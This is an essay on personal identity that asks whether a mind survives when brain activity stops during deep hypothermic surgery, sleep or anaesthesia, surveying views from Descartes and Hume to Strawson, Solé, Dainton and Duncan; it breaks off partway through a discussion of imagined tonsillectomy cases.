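# Whether a Mind Survives When Its Brain Activity Stops and Restarts

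## What a gap in a mind is and what is disputed about it

Surgeons use a procedure called deep hypothermic circulatory arrest for some repairs to the aorta, the large artery that carries blood out of the heart, that are impossible while blood is flowing through it. The team anaesthetises the patient and uses a machine to cool her blood until her body reaches about 20 °C or lower. As she cools, her electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp, goes flat. The team then stops the machine, and for a time her blood doesn't circulate. After finishing the repair, they warm her again. Hours later she wakes, knows her name and asks how the operation went.

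She and her family take it for granted that the woman who wakes is the woman who went under. Philosophers of personal identity, who study what it takes for a person to continue existing over time, have long asked whether such an assumption is right and what would make it right. Dreamless sleep raises the question on most nights, but deep cooling raises it more sharply because much of the patient's brain has stopped working, while a sleeper's brain keeps working.

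"Consciousness" can mean being awake or being well informed, but the sense that matters for this question is phenomenal consciousness, or experience. There is something it is like to taste chocolate, smell coffee or feel pain, as Duncan (2019) puts it in *A new argument for the phenomenal approach to personal persistence*, and a person is conscious whenever there is something it is like to be her, including when she dreams. Someone who watches an aeroplane cross the sky experiences each moment together with the next. Philosophers call experiences that a person has together in this way co-conscious, and a stream of consciousness is a run of experience in which each moment is co-conscious with the next. A gap is a period in which a person has no experience, whatever her brain is doing.

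### How much can stop

On the usual view, experience stops in dreamless sleep while the brain stays active. Neurons fire, blood supplies oxygen, and a shout or a shake wakes the sleeper. Under general anaesthesia, the pattern of brain activity changes and shaking does not wake the patient. High doses suppress activity, so that the EEG shows bursts separated by flat stretches. With deeper suppression, the EEG stays flat throughout. Doctors call this an isoelectric EEG or electrocerebral silence, but "silence" overstates what an EEG can show. Scalp electrodes pick up the combined activity of very many cells, mostly near the brain's surface, so a flat trace means only that no signal reached the electrodes strongly enough to register.

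When the circulation stops as well, the brain loses its supply of oxygen and sugar. Cold makes this survivable by slowing the chemistry that would otherwise destroy cells within minutes. Vitrification goes further than circulatory arrest. It cools tissue to a glass-like solid without ice crystals, which stops the chemistry. No human has woken from it. Philosophers are interested in it as a limiting case, in which almost nothing happens in the brain and only the arrangement of its parts remains.

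This ordering tracks what the brain loses, and experience does not decline in step with it. If a dreamless sleeper has no experience, she is no different in that respect from a vitrified brain. So anyone who thinks a mind's survival depends only on unbroken experience has to give the same verdict on a dreamless nap and an hour of circulatory arrest. Someone who thinks it depends on a feature of the brain can hold that the sleeper's mind survives but that some greater loss would end it, and then needs a reason for drawing the line there.

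Nobody observes a gap directly. The patient reports afterwards that she remembers nothing, but she would report the same thing whether she had experienced nothing or had experienced something and forgotten it.

### Three questions

What consciousness is, whether it stopped, whether the mind ended, and whether that was as bad as death are different questions. A tempting argument moves quickly from one to the next: consciousness is a process in the brain, and in the cooled patient that process stopped, so her mind came to an end, and from her point of view the operation was as bad as death.

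One dispute is whether the physical process underlying an experience must run without any breaks, however small, while the experience lasts. Introspection does little to settle this. Lee argues in *Consciousness & Continuity* that it leaves open whether even a perfectly smooth experience, such as hearing a pitch rise, is continuous or made up of discrete steps. Erdenk (2015), in *The Phenomenal Continuity Criterion of Personal Identity is Unwarranted*, cites an estimate of about 30 milliseconds for the shortest interval at which people can tell two experiences apart in time. Breaks shorter than that might well go unnoticed.

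Another disputed question is whether the mind after the gap is numerically the same as the mind before it, meaning one and the same mind and not just one exactly like it. Suppose a thief swaps a woman's bicycle for another of the same make, with the same scratches in the same places. She rides home without noticing, but the bicycle is not hers. If she had instead painted her own bicycle green, it would look different and still be the one she bought. Madden (2024) points out in *Personal Identity and the Self* that "identity" can concern either how many persons there are or how similar a person has stayed in some respect that matters. The dispute about gaps is over the number of persons or minds, since everyone agrees that the patient who wakes is very like the patient who went under.

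The remaining question is whether the person before the gap has reason for egoistic concern about the person after it. Egoistic concern is the special concern a person has for her own future experiences. For example, she worries about her own dentist appointment in a way she doesn't worry about a stranger's.

Experience might need unbroken brain activity for as long as it lasts, while the mind that has it might survive a gap in that activity, much as a violin survives the rests between notes. Whether a future person will be the same person as the patient also does not settle whether she has reason to care about that person as she cares about herself. Suppose her body lives on for years without regaining consciousness. If a person is a living organism, that body is still her, but beforehand she had nothing in those years to dread or look forward to. Conversely, a patient could accept that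 a numerically new mind will wake in her bed and still care about it just as she would care about herself, because it will have her memories and carry out her plans. In *Is Psychology What Matters in Survival?*, Gustafsson examines and criticises an account on which psychological continuity, meaning overlapping links of memory, belief, intention and character, is exactly what justifies special concern for a future person. The account, as he states it, does not mention identity.

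### Sleep from Descartes to Hume

The modern dispute began with sleep. In *Objections to Descartes's Meditations, and his Replies* (1641), Pierre Gassendi suggested that any action would prove that one exists. René Descartes, who approached the mind through what he could not doubt, answered that walking would not, since a dreamer can seem to walk while lying still. He could be certain of his awareness of walking, which is a thought, and he concluded that he was a thinking thing. If thinking is to a mind what taking up space is to a body, then a mind that has stopped thinking is as impossible as a body with no size, and his followers defended the doctrine that the mind always thinks. On their view there are no gaps to explain, because even the soundest sleeper is thinking and forgets it.

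John Locke, in *Of Ideas*, the second book of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), replied that the Cartesian argument that the soul always thinks assumes its own conclusion. He could prove in the same way that his watch had thought all night, by supposing that watches think while the balance moves. Locke considered thinking one of the soul's operations, as motion is one of the body's, and held that the soul can stop thinking just as the body can stop moving. He claimed that "every drowsy nod" shakes the Cartesian doctrine, because people woken from sleep cannot say what they were supposedly thinking. He also knew a scholar with a good memory who had never dreamed until he had a fever in his mid-twenties.

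These observations are weaker than Locke took them to be, because a sleeper who thought but instantly forgot would give the same report. His argument about Socrates is better. Suppose the soul of Socrates has pleasures and pains at night that the waking Socrates doesn't know about, and he cares no more about them than about those of a stranger in the Indies. Then, Locke says, the sleeping thinker and the waking man are two persons. If he is right, even unbroken hidden thinking would not help a person survive the night. Locke did not conclude that a dreamless sleeper has no soul. He wrote that experience shows that something in people has a power to think, and a person can have this power while not thinking.

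In *New Essays on Human Understanding*, his commentary on Locke from the first years of the eighteenth century, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz took the Cartesian side for his own reasons. He held that no body is ever wholly at rest and, more generally, that no substance is ever without activity. In the mind, this activity consists largely of perceptions too small, too many or too unvarying to notice. A person on the shore hears the roar of the sea only because each wave affects her a little, though she could not pick out the sound of one. Similarly, he thought the loudest noise in the world would not wake a sleeper who had no perception of its quiet beginning. He held that these faint perceptions preserve traces of earlier states and make someone the same individual throughout, even when conscious memory has gone.

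The example of the noise shows that something in the sleeper registers the sound, but not that she experiences it. Leibniz's system allows for this difference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Gottfried Leibniz* explains that only some of the simple substances he called monads are aware of what they perceive, and that he compared the condition of the lowest monads to human stupor or dreamless sleep. On that reading, he could have accepted that experience stops at night while denying that the mind does. The cooled patient is a harder case for him because no noise will wake her, so he can rely only on the general principle that substances are never idle.

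In *Of personal identity*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), David Hume looked inward for a lasting self and found only particular perceptions, such as heat or cold, love or hatred, and pain or pleasure. He concluded that a mind is a collection of these perceptions in rapid succession. While sound sleep removes them all, he wrote, he "may truly be said not to exist."

Hume also explained why hardly anyone believes this. A man who hears a noise stop and start again says it is the same noise, although the two sounds are only alike and nothing but their cause is numerically the same. A parish whose brick church has fallen down builds another in stone and calls it the same church. The first thing is gone before the second arrives, so nobody sees them side by side and notices that there are two. Likewise, the woman in the recovery room never meets the patient who went under,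 and she would feel just as sure of being that patient even if she were only an exact likeness. Her conviction and her family's therefore cannot settle whether she is the same person, though this is no evidence that she is someone new.

### The bridge problem

Hume thought the identity people ascribe to minds is a fiction, but his remark about sleep is a difficulty for philosophers who think that minds really do last and that experience makes them last. Dainton and Bayne defend such a view in *Consciousness as a guide to personal persistence*, where they argue that personal identity depends on continuity within a stream of consciousness rather than continuity of memory and character. Experiences are directly co-conscious only over very short stretches, so a waking day is held together by a chain of brief, overlapping phases. The chain breaks at night, because no experience from Monday evening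 overlaps with any from Tuesday morning. It therefore explains why all of Monday's experiences belong to one mind, but not why Monday's and Tuesday's do.

This is the bridge problem, the problem of explaining how a mind defined by its stream of consciousness survives a gap. In its plainest form it is a clash between three statements:

1. An earlier mind and a later one are the same only if an unbroken stream of consciousness links them.
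2. Dreamless sleep and anaesthesia break the stream.
3. The mind that wakes is the mind that fell asleep.

Any two of these can be true together, but not all three. In its summary of Dainton's *The Phenomenal Self*, Oxford University Press calls losses of consciousness the most pressing problem for any account based on experience.

The best-known reasons for tying minds to streams do not quite establish statement 1. Duncan argues from a simple thought such as "2 + 2 = 4", which takes at least a few milliseconds to think. The thinker can be certain that the whole thought is hers, so she can be certain that she lasted as long as it did. If the argument works, it shows that an unbroken stream is enough for survival, but not that one is required. A philosopher can therefore accept Duncan's argument and deny statement 1, though she then has to say what else allows a mind to survive when the stream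 stops. Dainton (2015), in *From Phenomenal Selves to Hyperselves*, rejects the idea that subjects are essentially conscious because it implies that they could not survive a period of unconsciousness.

Statement 2 is also disputed. Gustafsson has suggested that the last experience before a gap connects directly with the first one after it, provided the same brain produces both. Erdenk objects that this makes the connection depend on the brain rather than on the stream. Giving up statement 1 may not solve the problem either. Labukt's *Some Problems for the Phenomenal Approach to Personal Identity* (2023) describes imaginary cases in which a lasting capacity for consciousness seems neither necessary nor sufficient for survival.

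There are five main views of what happens to the patient. Some philosophers reject statement 3 and say that a stream cannot restart once it has ended, so a new mind wakes with the old one's memories. Others, including Dainton, say that a mind lasts as long as its capacity for consciousness does, even when it isn't using that capacity. Defenders of psychological continuity say that she survives because the woman who wakes inherits her memories, beliefs, intentions and character. A fourth group says that her survival depends on something that need not be conscious, either the living human animal, which is the view of the animalists Madden discusses, or an immaterial soul. The last group, whose view descends from Hume's, says that no lasting self existed before the operation, so the operation could not have ended one.

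## The view that a restarted mind is a new one

Suppose a woman tastes a piece of chocolate for ten seconds without a break. Labukt, who uses this example, finds it hard to see how she could be gone by the end. Even if aliens painlessly replaced all her memories or gave her a new body during those seconds, she would still seem to be the one tasting the chocolate. If she learned beforehand that whoever was there after ten seconds would then be tortured, she would have good reason to be afraid. Dainton builds his theory on this intuition. According to Oxford University Press's summary of his case, people can easily imagine surviving the most dramatic changes in their psychology as long as their stream of consciousness continues.

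So a subject seems to go wherever its stream goes. Anyone who thinks that a restarted mind is a new one also needs the converse, that the subject can't continue without the stream, and the chocolate example doesn't show that. A train carries its passengers while it runs, but they don't cease to exist when it stops.

Labukt also points out a risk of arguing in a circle. If two experiences belong to one stream because one person has them both, we can't then explain her survival by saying that they belong to one stream. Dainton avoids this by starting from co-consciousness, a relation between experiences that he can describe without mentioning who has them.

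### Strawson's short-lived subjects

The British philosopher Galen Strawson argues for the converse. In an unfinished draft, *What is the relation between an experience, the subject of the experience*, he imagines a man called Louis who has a single two-second experience and is completely unconscious before and after it. Most psychologists and philosophers would say that Louis, the whole human being, has the experience. Others would say that something inside him has it, a self or inner presence. On both views, the subject exists before and after the two seconds without experiencing anything. Strawson proposes another use of "subject", which he calls thin. A thin subject exists at a given time only if it is having an experience at that time, so Louis's thin subject lasts two seconds.

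Strawson thinks nobody can sensibly deny that thin subjects exist, because an experience has to be an experience for someone or something. If there could be intense pain with nobody in pain, there would be no point in stopping it. But so far he has only introduced a way of counting subjects. One could also define "dancer" so that a dancer exists only while someone is dancing, without implying that anyone dies when the dancing stops. His view becomes controversial in the *Metaphysics* chapters of his book *Selves*, where he argues that thin subjects are as good a candidate as anything else for what people call selves, and perhaps a better one.

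Strawson is a materialist, and the obvious rival to his view among materialists is that the self is a brain system that lasts through the night. He calls this view reasonable and doesn't expect to argue anyone out of it. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Selves*, he objects that brain systems are not unified enough to be genuine single things. Thomas Nagel's review of the book, London Review of Books' *The I in Me*, clarifies what sort of unity is missing. A man who is listening to Schubert, watching the sunset, drinking wine and trying to remember where he put the car keys experiences all of this at once, which makes him a single subject at that moment. Strawson thinks the subject who saw the late news is the same one who hears the alarm clock only if they are united in the same experiential way. The brain's continued existence doesn't provide that unity, and neither does a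 soul if it is only something in which experiences occur. Strawson agrees with Descartes that a mind is nothing over and above its experiencing, but unlike Descartes, he thinks the experiencing keeps stopping.

If he is right, the subject of Monday's last experience ends when that experience does. He thinks this happens during the day too. A gap in experience is enough to end a subject, but a new subject can also begin when one experience follows another without a gap. In the draft he bets that human subjects last about three seconds at most, and many of them much less. At that rate, a person would be at least 19,200 subjects in sixteen waking hours. *The Necklace View of the Self* (2019) quotes his image: the selves exist one after another, like pearls on a string. The patient would already have been hundreds of subjects on her way to the operating theatre, before anyone cooled her.

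Some of Strawson's evidence for such short lives is introspective. In his 1996 London Review of Books essay *The Sense of the Self*, he reports that when he is alone and thinking, his consciousness seems to be "continually restarting" after moments of complete absence, which people overlook as they overlook their own blinks. The psychologist William James had described consciousness as a stream. *On the temporal continuity of human consciousness* contrasts the two descriptions and gives Strawson's explanation that consciousness seems to flow because its content is often much the same before and after a break.

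This evidence is weak, as Strawson partly admits. He allows that he may be generalising rashly from his own case, and that settling the matter would require observing consciousness while it was unobserved. But his argument about unity doesn't depend on the three-second bet. If the argument works, a single gap in a lifetime would be enough to separate one subject from the next.

The argument is more vulnerable in requiring that whatever unites a mind over time be the same kind of thing that unites it at a moment. Eleven footballers are one team during a match because they are playing together, but they remain one team between matches because of their contracts and their club. Likewise, co-consciousness might unite a mind at a moment, while something else, such as a lasting capacity for consciousness, unites it over years. Strawson gives reasons to be dissatisfied with the candidates for what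 unites a mind over time. Nagel shares much of this dissatisfaction but doesn't conclude that there is nothing to find. He thinks people's conviction that they last calls for a different theory of the self, which he says he does not have.

Strawson also has to explain what a three-second subject could be like, since it seems unable to contain a knowledge of French or algebra, or a political conviction. In *Selves* he takes seriously the idea that subjects are "creatures of the surface", which have the experiences of someone who knows French without containing the knowledge. The knowledge belongs to the lasting human being, whose brain stores it. This account is coherent, but it implies that much of what the patient hopes to keep, including her memories and her character, belongs to the human being, who survives the operation. Nagel suspects that Strawson has described a world with no selves,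 only human beings and their experiences.

### Solé's replica problem

Ricard Solé, who studies complex systems at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, reaches a similar conclusion about stopped brains without a theory of what subjects are. In *Consciousness, brains and the replica problem* (2007), he starts from real cases. People have recovered from severe accidental hypothermia after hours with no pulse and no detectable brain activity. Researchers have also cooled pigs to the point of clinical brain death, and the animals that survived showed no detectable impairment. Solé asks whether the consciousness that returns is the one that stopped.

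Solé writes $A$ for a brain and $C$ for the conscious experience it produces, and the pair $\{A, C\}$ defines an individual. The symbol $\phi_c$ means that there is no consciousness, $S$ is whatever stops the brain's activity and $R$ is whatever restarts it. The ordinary belief about the patient is then:

$$\{A, C\} \xrightarrow{S} \{A, \phi_c\} \xrightarrow{R} \{A, C\}$$

He thinks that the last term should be $\{A, C'\}$, where $C'$ is a different consciousness from $C$. The argument goes as follows.

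1. Make a perfect copy of the brain, with no activity in it: $\{A', \phi_c\}$.
2. If someone activated the copy, it would produce its own experience, $C'$. This would not be $C$, although no outside observer could find any difference between the two brains.
3. Stop the original brain, which gives $\{A, \phi_c\}$.
4. Take the stopped original out and put the stopped copy in its place. No measurement could detect the exchange, so $\{A, \phi_c\} \equiv \{A', \phi_c\}$.
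5. Restart the brain. Since it is the copy, the experience it produces is $C'$.
6. But the stopped original and the stopped copy were interchangeable. So restarting the original would also have produced $C'$.

Solé applies the conclusion to surgery under profound hypothermia, where he says the patient would "never truly wake up". Someone else would wake, with her memories and outward features but a different consciousness. On his view, any interruption to the stream of consciousness ends the self irreversibly. He concedes that quantum mechanics forbids perfect copies, but this does not undermine the argument, which needs only an imaginary copy.

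### Where the replica argument goes wrong

The sign $\equiv$ changes meaning during the argument. At step 4 it means that no measurement could tell the two brains apart, but by step 6 it has to mean that they would produce the same experience. These are different claims, just as the thief's substitute bicycle can match the original in every scratch and still not be the woman's own. Solé argues at step 2 that two brains can be indistinguishable and yet produce different experiences. If that is possible when both are running, he can't assume that it is impossible when both restart.

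This mistake is easy to make because "identity" is ambiguous, as Madden points out. *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (2015), a paper on transferring minds to computers, takes mathematical identity to require identical states, so a middle-aged man doesn't have exactly the same identity as the child he was. It treats survival as a separate question.

Solé's argument also works in reverse. If the restarted original produces $C$, as people ordinarily believe, then so does the restarted copy, because the stopped original and the stopped copy are interchangeable. The patient therefore survives the replacement of her entire brain. The notation gives no reason to prefer either direction. Solé's version looks compelling only because he treats what the copy would produce as obvious and what the original would produce as an open question.

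The symbol $C'$ has a smaller problem. If doctors restarted both brains, each in its own body, the two people who woke up would have separate consciousnesses, as twins do. So $C'$ at step 6 can only mean some consciousness other than $C$, not the specific one that the copy would have had.

Neither of two possible explanations for why the copy's experience differs from the original's supports Solé's conclusion that a restarted mind is a new one. The difference might arise because the copy is a different object, made of different matter. In that case the original brain should produce $C$ when it restarts, since it is the same object. Alternatively, experience might depend only on how a brain's parts are arranged. Then a copy that starts up after the original has stopped might carry on $C$, which is what people who hope to live on as copies made from a recording believe.

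His conclusion that the patient's mind is new does follow if $C$ belongs to one particular run of brain activity, so that any later run is a new consciousness whichever brain it takes place in. But then the argument doesn't need the copy, because this premise implies the conclusion by itself, and nothing about replicas supports the premise.

The reasoning also applies to a brain that never stops. Suppose the copy is already running, in step with the original molecule for molecule, and a surgeon swaps the two so fast that activity in the skull never pauses. Solé accepts that no experiment could distinguish $A$ from $A'$ at the moment of copying, even with both active. By the standard of step 4, then, $\{A, C\} \equiv \{A', C'\}$. The copy brings $C'$ with it, so the original would also have gone on to produce $C'$ if left in place. Everyone would therefore be losing their consciousness to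 a new one at every moment, even if their brain activity were never interrupted.

Solé could reply that the running original has a tie to $C$ that the running copy lacks. That seems right, but no measurement of the brains would reveal this tie. If two running brains can differ in a way that no measurement reveals, so can two stopped ones, because one was producing $C$ that morning and the other has never produced anything.

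One could also accept the result. Luiz Carlos Ryff, a physicist at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, describes where that leads in *Reasons, Persons, and Physics* (2021). He considers whether two exact duplicates might differ in consciousness because they consist of different particles, and objects that the body constantly replaces its atoms. If different particles meant a different consciousness, a person would be like a car whose parts a mechanic keeps replacing until none of the originals is left. Her life would be a succession of replicas, and her plans for the future would be plans for later replicas who inherit her memories. Ryff calls this way of thinking highly questionable. It is at least more consistent than Solé's position, but it gives a cooled brain no special importance.

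### Gustafsson's unbroken stream

Gustafsson thinks that a person's existence can depend on actual experience and still last for decades, because ordinary unconsciousness doesn't break the stream of consciousness. In 2011 he argued that the experiences on either side of a gap can be co-conscious in Dainton's sense. A sleeper would experience the last moment before sleep together with the first moment after it, much as she experiences neighbouring moments of an afternoon, as if the hours between had not occurred. On this proposal, the length of the gap doesn't affect whether the two experiences are co-conscious.

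This would solve the bridge problem, since it keeps the demand for an unbroken stream and lets the patient live. Labukt suspects that such a connection is possible but sees little reason to think it happens. Gustafsson's evidence is a very small number of introspective reports, and most people might well report the opposite. Labukt does not treat those opposite reports as a refutation, because someone who seems to find a break in her experience overnight may only have a gap in her memory. Even if she examines her experience as soon as she wakes, she may already have forgotten her last dream, or its trace in her first waking moment may be too faint for her to notice while confused and half awake.

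Strawson's explanation of why consciousness seems to flow also weakens the reports as evidence. If matching content before and after a break can make two separate experiences seem like one stream, a sleeper who feels she picked up exactly where she left off would feel that way whether or not Gustafsson is right.

The proposal is harder to believe for deep cooling than for a nap. In waking life, successive experiences may overlap because the brain activity behind one is still fading when the next begins, which Strawson mentions as a possibility. If experiences join this way, a patient whose brain activity has stopped has no fading activity for her first waking experience to overlap with. Gustafsson can still appeal to the requirement that the same brain produce both experiences, but that faces Erdenk's objection.

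Labukt's other objection applies even if the proposal is true of every night's sleep. Gustafsson's account still implies that if just one experience were not co-conscious with the next one from the same brain, the person would end and a numerically new one would begin. Labukt finds this very hard to believe, because most people think their stream of consciousness breaks in this way during dreamless sleep.

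### Dying every night

Without Gustafsson's help, the view implies that anyone who has her tonsils out under a general anaesthetic ceases to exist, and so does anyone who sleeps without dreaming, if experience really does stop then. But Labukt speaks of overwhelming agreement that people survive dreamless sleep. Solé thinks that copying a brain might one day preserve someone's memories and feelings, but that something will inevitably be lost. Yet he can't point to anything that a patient waking from anaesthesia would miss.

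Strawson admits that his view is far from common sense, but he doesn't think that people die each night in the ordinary sense. He holds that "I" has two correct uses. In Nagel's examples, someone who says "I'll meet you in front of Carnegie Hall" is talking about a human being, and someone who thinks "I hear an oboe" is talking about the subject of an experience. The human being sleeps, wakes and turns up at Carnegie Hall, but the subject that heard the oboe is gone. This answer makes his view easier to accept by conceding that, in one correct sense, the patient is still there.

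Strawson describes himself as "Episodic", meaning that when he thinks of himself as an inner self, he has no sense that this self was there in the past or will be there later. In the 1996 essay, which he wrote in January, he still reports feeling anxious about a lecture he had to give in March. He attributes the anxiety to an innate instinct for self-preservation, which works whether or not he believes that the same self will give the lecture. This instinct explains why people would still be concerned for their own futures if the view were true. It doesn't show that the concern would be reasonable, since people also have innate fears of things that can't hurt them.

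Strawson could also give a more radical answer. In *Why I have no future*, he argues that a painless, unforeseen death takes nothing away from the person who dies, because her future isn't something she owns and could lose, just as a piece of string loses nothing by not being longer. He doesn't derive this from his theory of short-lived selves, and he thinks it is true of whole human beings and of people who feel that they last. But if he is right, nightly endings take nothing away either, because they are painless and unnoticed.

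*Death's Deprivations* (2007) calls the comparison puzzling and asks about a piece of string that had the opportunity to be longer until someone cut it. In correspondence that Strawson quotes, the philosopher Jeff McMahan objected that mourners grieve partly for the misfortune of the person who died, which on Strawson's account is a mistake. Strawson is not persuaded, but he raises a difficulty of his own. When he was severely depressed, he wanted not to go on living. If nobody can take his future from him, it is hard to see how anyone could spare him from it either. He suggests that he really wanted the present to stop.

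The answer also implies something the patient would not want, that she has no reason on her own account to prefer a successful operation to a fatal one. If a painless ending takes nothing from her, she loses nothing when a new mind wakes in the recovery room, but she also loses nothing if she dies on the table and no mind wakes. Strawson accepts this in his own case. Leaving aside the unhappiness of others, he finds he has no preference between being alive tomorrow morning and being dead.

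## The view that a mind survives by keeping its capacity for consciousness

Most philosophers who tie survival to consciousness think that a dreamless sleeper survives for as long as she could still have experiences, even though her stream of consciousness has stopped. She keeps her capacity for consciousness while she sleeps, just as a Finnish speaker keeps her ability to speak Finnish while she is silent. This capacity is a state that would produce experience if something suitably triggered it, and as long as it is unbroken, it links the mind that falls asleep to the mind that wakes. On this answer to the bridge problem, the patient survives although her stream breaks, because survival doesn't require an unbroken stream.

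Defenders of this view have to show that survival depends on consciousness rather than on memory, character or the body. They also have to show that the capacity for consciousness is enough for survival when consciousness is absent, which has proved harder.

### Streams that outlast memory and body

Dainton and Bayne start from a puzzle by the philosopher Bernard Williams, which Erdenk retells. A prisoner learns that her captors will torture her. In the first version, a machine moves her memories, beliefs and character into another body, and the captors torture that body. She expects to feel all of it. In the second version, the machine stores her memories and character and replaces them with somebody else's, and the captors torture her own body. She is still afraid, because she expects the torture to hurt even without her memories. People who hear only the first version conclude that she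 goes where her psychology goes, while people who hear only the second conclude that she stays with her body after her psychology has left.

Dainton and Bayne argue that the puzzle disappears once the storyteller specifies what happens to the person's stream of consciousness. They imagine a stream diverter, a device that redirects a stream from one brain to another without changing anyone's memories or character. Gottlieb's *Persistence Without Personhood* (2021) describes the two swaps they consider. If the devices exchange both your stream and your psychology with Smith's, you end up in Smith's body. If they exchange only the psychologies, you stay in your own body, because your stream continues in your brain, now with Smith's memories. On their view, you go where your stream goes, even if you lose your body or your psychology.

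In each swap you go wherever two of the three things (stream, psychology and body) go together, so a majority might be what counts. Another of Dainton and Bayne's cases is evidence against this. In it, a woman permanently loses all consciousness, but her body goes on walking, talking and making plans so normally that nobody notices. Philosophers call such a being a zombie. She keeps her psychology and her body, yet they suspect that many people would respond to this prospect much as they would to imminent death: "one aspect of my mind might survive, but I won't!" Labukt has the same reaction. He thinks he would be gone, not merely missing some pleasant experiences.

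The view also fits how people think about dementia. A patient with severe dementia loses almost all memory of her past, can't pursue long-term plans and may change greatly in character. If those things make her who she is, she will have ceased to exist by the time the dementia is severe. Nobody could then come to suffer from severe dementia, and a person would have no direct self-interested reason to arrange good care for the later patient. Labukt points out that a view based on consciousness avoids these conclusions, because even the worst affected patients seem able to feel. Dainton and Bayne think a few basic bodily feelings would be enough for survival.

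Duncan wants to reach the same conclusion without relying on people's reactions to strange stories. In his direct argument, he uses the thinker's certainty that she lasts through the thought "2 + 2 = 4" to argue against rival views. Suppose that while you think the thought, aliens painlessly destroy everything in your body except your cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, which they keep working normally. The thought continues undisturbed and you are as certain as ever that you thought it, so you survived. But a cerebrum on its own is not an animal, so your survival can't consist in an animal's survival. If a neuroscientist instead erases your memories during the thought, the same reasoning rules out the view that survival consists in keeping your memories.

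Duncan completes the argument by elimination. If a stream of consciousness can continue without some feature, a person can survive without it, so no correct theory can require that feature, either alone or together with something else. A rival theory could still treat the feature as one of several ways to survive, but then two different people could each meet one of the conditions. Suppose Peter survives as anyone who has either his brain or his right arm. If surgeons attach his arm to Quinton, Peter is identical both to Quinton and to the one-armed man who has his brain, which is impossible because they are two people. Duncan concludes that survival consists either in the stream itself or in something the stream requires.

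This argument doesn't show that a subject survives sleep. Strawson could accept that one subject lasts through the thought "2 + 2 = 4" and add that it ends when the thought does. Duncan says that a mind survives by keeping its capacity for consciousness, not by having an unbroken stream of it, because he had a nap that day and "made it through". He says that this is obvious and that nearly everyone agrees, but allows that it may be an appeal to intuition. That is a reasonable place to start, but it means that the certainty he claims about someone who is thinking doesn't extend to someone who is asleep.

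### What has to last through the night

Dainton has the most worked-out account of what a capacity is and when two belong together. He begins with anything that can directly produce experience, which in a human being is presumably some system in the brain. Call this system, as it is at a moment $t$, $S_t$. Two such systems at different times, $S_t$ and $S_{t'}$, are directly linked if one of these conditions holds:

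1. Both are producing experiences, and those experiences are directly co-conscious.
2. They are not both producing experiences, but if they were, those experiences would be directly co-conscious.

Systems further apart in time belong to the same subject if a chain of direct links joins them.

When a woman sleeps without dreaming from midnight to seven, nothing in her brain is producing experience at three in the morning. But if she had been awake at that moment and the next, she would have experienced the two together, as she does in the daytime. The same is true of each pair of neighbouring moments all night, so a chain of these capacities links her last thought in the evening to her first in the morning. Those two thoughts need not be co-conscious with each other, so Dainton doesn't have to say, as Gustafsson does, that the stream of consciousness itself continues across the gap. In its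 full form, Dainton's account, which he calls the C-theory, holds that a subject is just a system of such capacities.

A reviewer of *The Phenomenal Self* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raised a difficulty for Dainton's claim that a person survives if the range of experiences available to her stays the same, even if her brain turns into a lump of silicates. Many people probably have the same range of possible experiences, and so would an exact duplicate, so the range alone can't identify which later person is the sleeper. Other theories use causal links between earlier and later states to do this, but Dainton refuses to. In 2015 he says that a capacity's identity depends on its particular physical base as well as on what triggers it and what it produces. This distinguishes the sleeper from her duplicate, whose capacities have a different base, but it also makes the brain matter more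 than his remark about silicates suggested.

A chain can also branch. If surgeons could divide a brain into two working halves and put each in a new body, each half might have a direct link to the original brain. Dainton accepts that the original person would then be both of the later ones, and he explains this by comparing it to time travel, in which one person can be in two places at once. Erdenk finds this unacceptable because two people with separate brains and bodies would have to make up a single person. Duncan suspects that the unity of consciousness makes such a division impossible, but leaves defending that claim for another occasion.

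Duncan's own criterion is that a person has the capacity for consciousness at a time if her parts, arranged as they then are, either make her conscious or would do so given appropriate stimulation. Alarm clocks, cold water, vigorous shaking and cardiopulmonary resuscitation all count as stimulation. But stimulation may not add or remove any of the parts directly responsible for consciousness, or rearrange them beyond the small changes that any stimulation causes. Without a limit like this, a lump of tissue would have the capacity merely because someone could rebuild it into a brain.

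Duncan suggests a test for whether a capacity for consciousness stays the same from one moment to the next. It involves removing every part and connection that the earlier and later capacities don't share, then asking whether what is left could still be conscious. The capacity survives a change to one neuron because the rest could still be conscious, but replacing the whole cerebrum creates a new capacity because what is left could not be. Small changes that each preserve the capacity may replace everything over the years, so a man can have the same capacity for consciousness that he had at eight.

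McMahan sets a stricter condition on the brain. He argues in *The Metaphysics of Brain Death* (1995) that a person is not the same thing as her organism, and that she ceases to exist when she irreversibly loses the capacity for consciousness, even if her heart and lungs keep working. In his later book, which McGee (2016) quotes, his criterion is "physical and minimal functional continuity of the brain", where "brain" means only the regions in which consciousness arises. Minemura (2026) explains in *Identity, the badness of death, and a life-processes basis* that the capacity need not be in use, but the original tissue must retain it. The tissue's matter can be replaced, but only slowly. On this view, a replica with perfect copies of a person's memories is somebody else, and the person has no egoistic reason to care about its future.

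In *Identity, Consciousness and Value* (1990), Peter Unger also requires the brain to carry a person's mind continuously. He thinks the person must keep core mental abilities, such as simple reasoning, as well as the capacity to feel. Duncan's position lies between Unger's and that of Dainton and Bayne, because he thinks a survivor's experiences can be simple but must include some experience of herself.

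### Four tonsillectomies

All of these versions imply that people survive dreamless sleep and ordinary anaesthesia, since waking someone from either doesn't require rebuilding her brain. A drug-induced coma may also leave the structures that produce consciousness intact. But in some reversible comas those structures are probably damaged, so that for a while no amount of stimulation would wake the patient. On Duncan's definition, she no longer has the capacity for consciousness, so she no longer exists, and if her brain heals, a new person wakes up.

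Duncan accepts this. He imagines that a brain injury destroys Aurora's capacity for consciousness. Her brain later heals, and someone wakes "as if from the dead". On his view, that person is not Aurora. He grants that this may look wrong, and he sketches an amendment for those who believe that people can go out of existence and come back.

Labukt uses a series of imaginary operations to test how much damage a person could survive. In each one, you have your tonsils out under anaesthetic and experience nothing. A person then wakes at the expected time, with a brain made of exactly the same matter in the same arrangement. The operations differ only in what happens between the anaesthetic and the waking.

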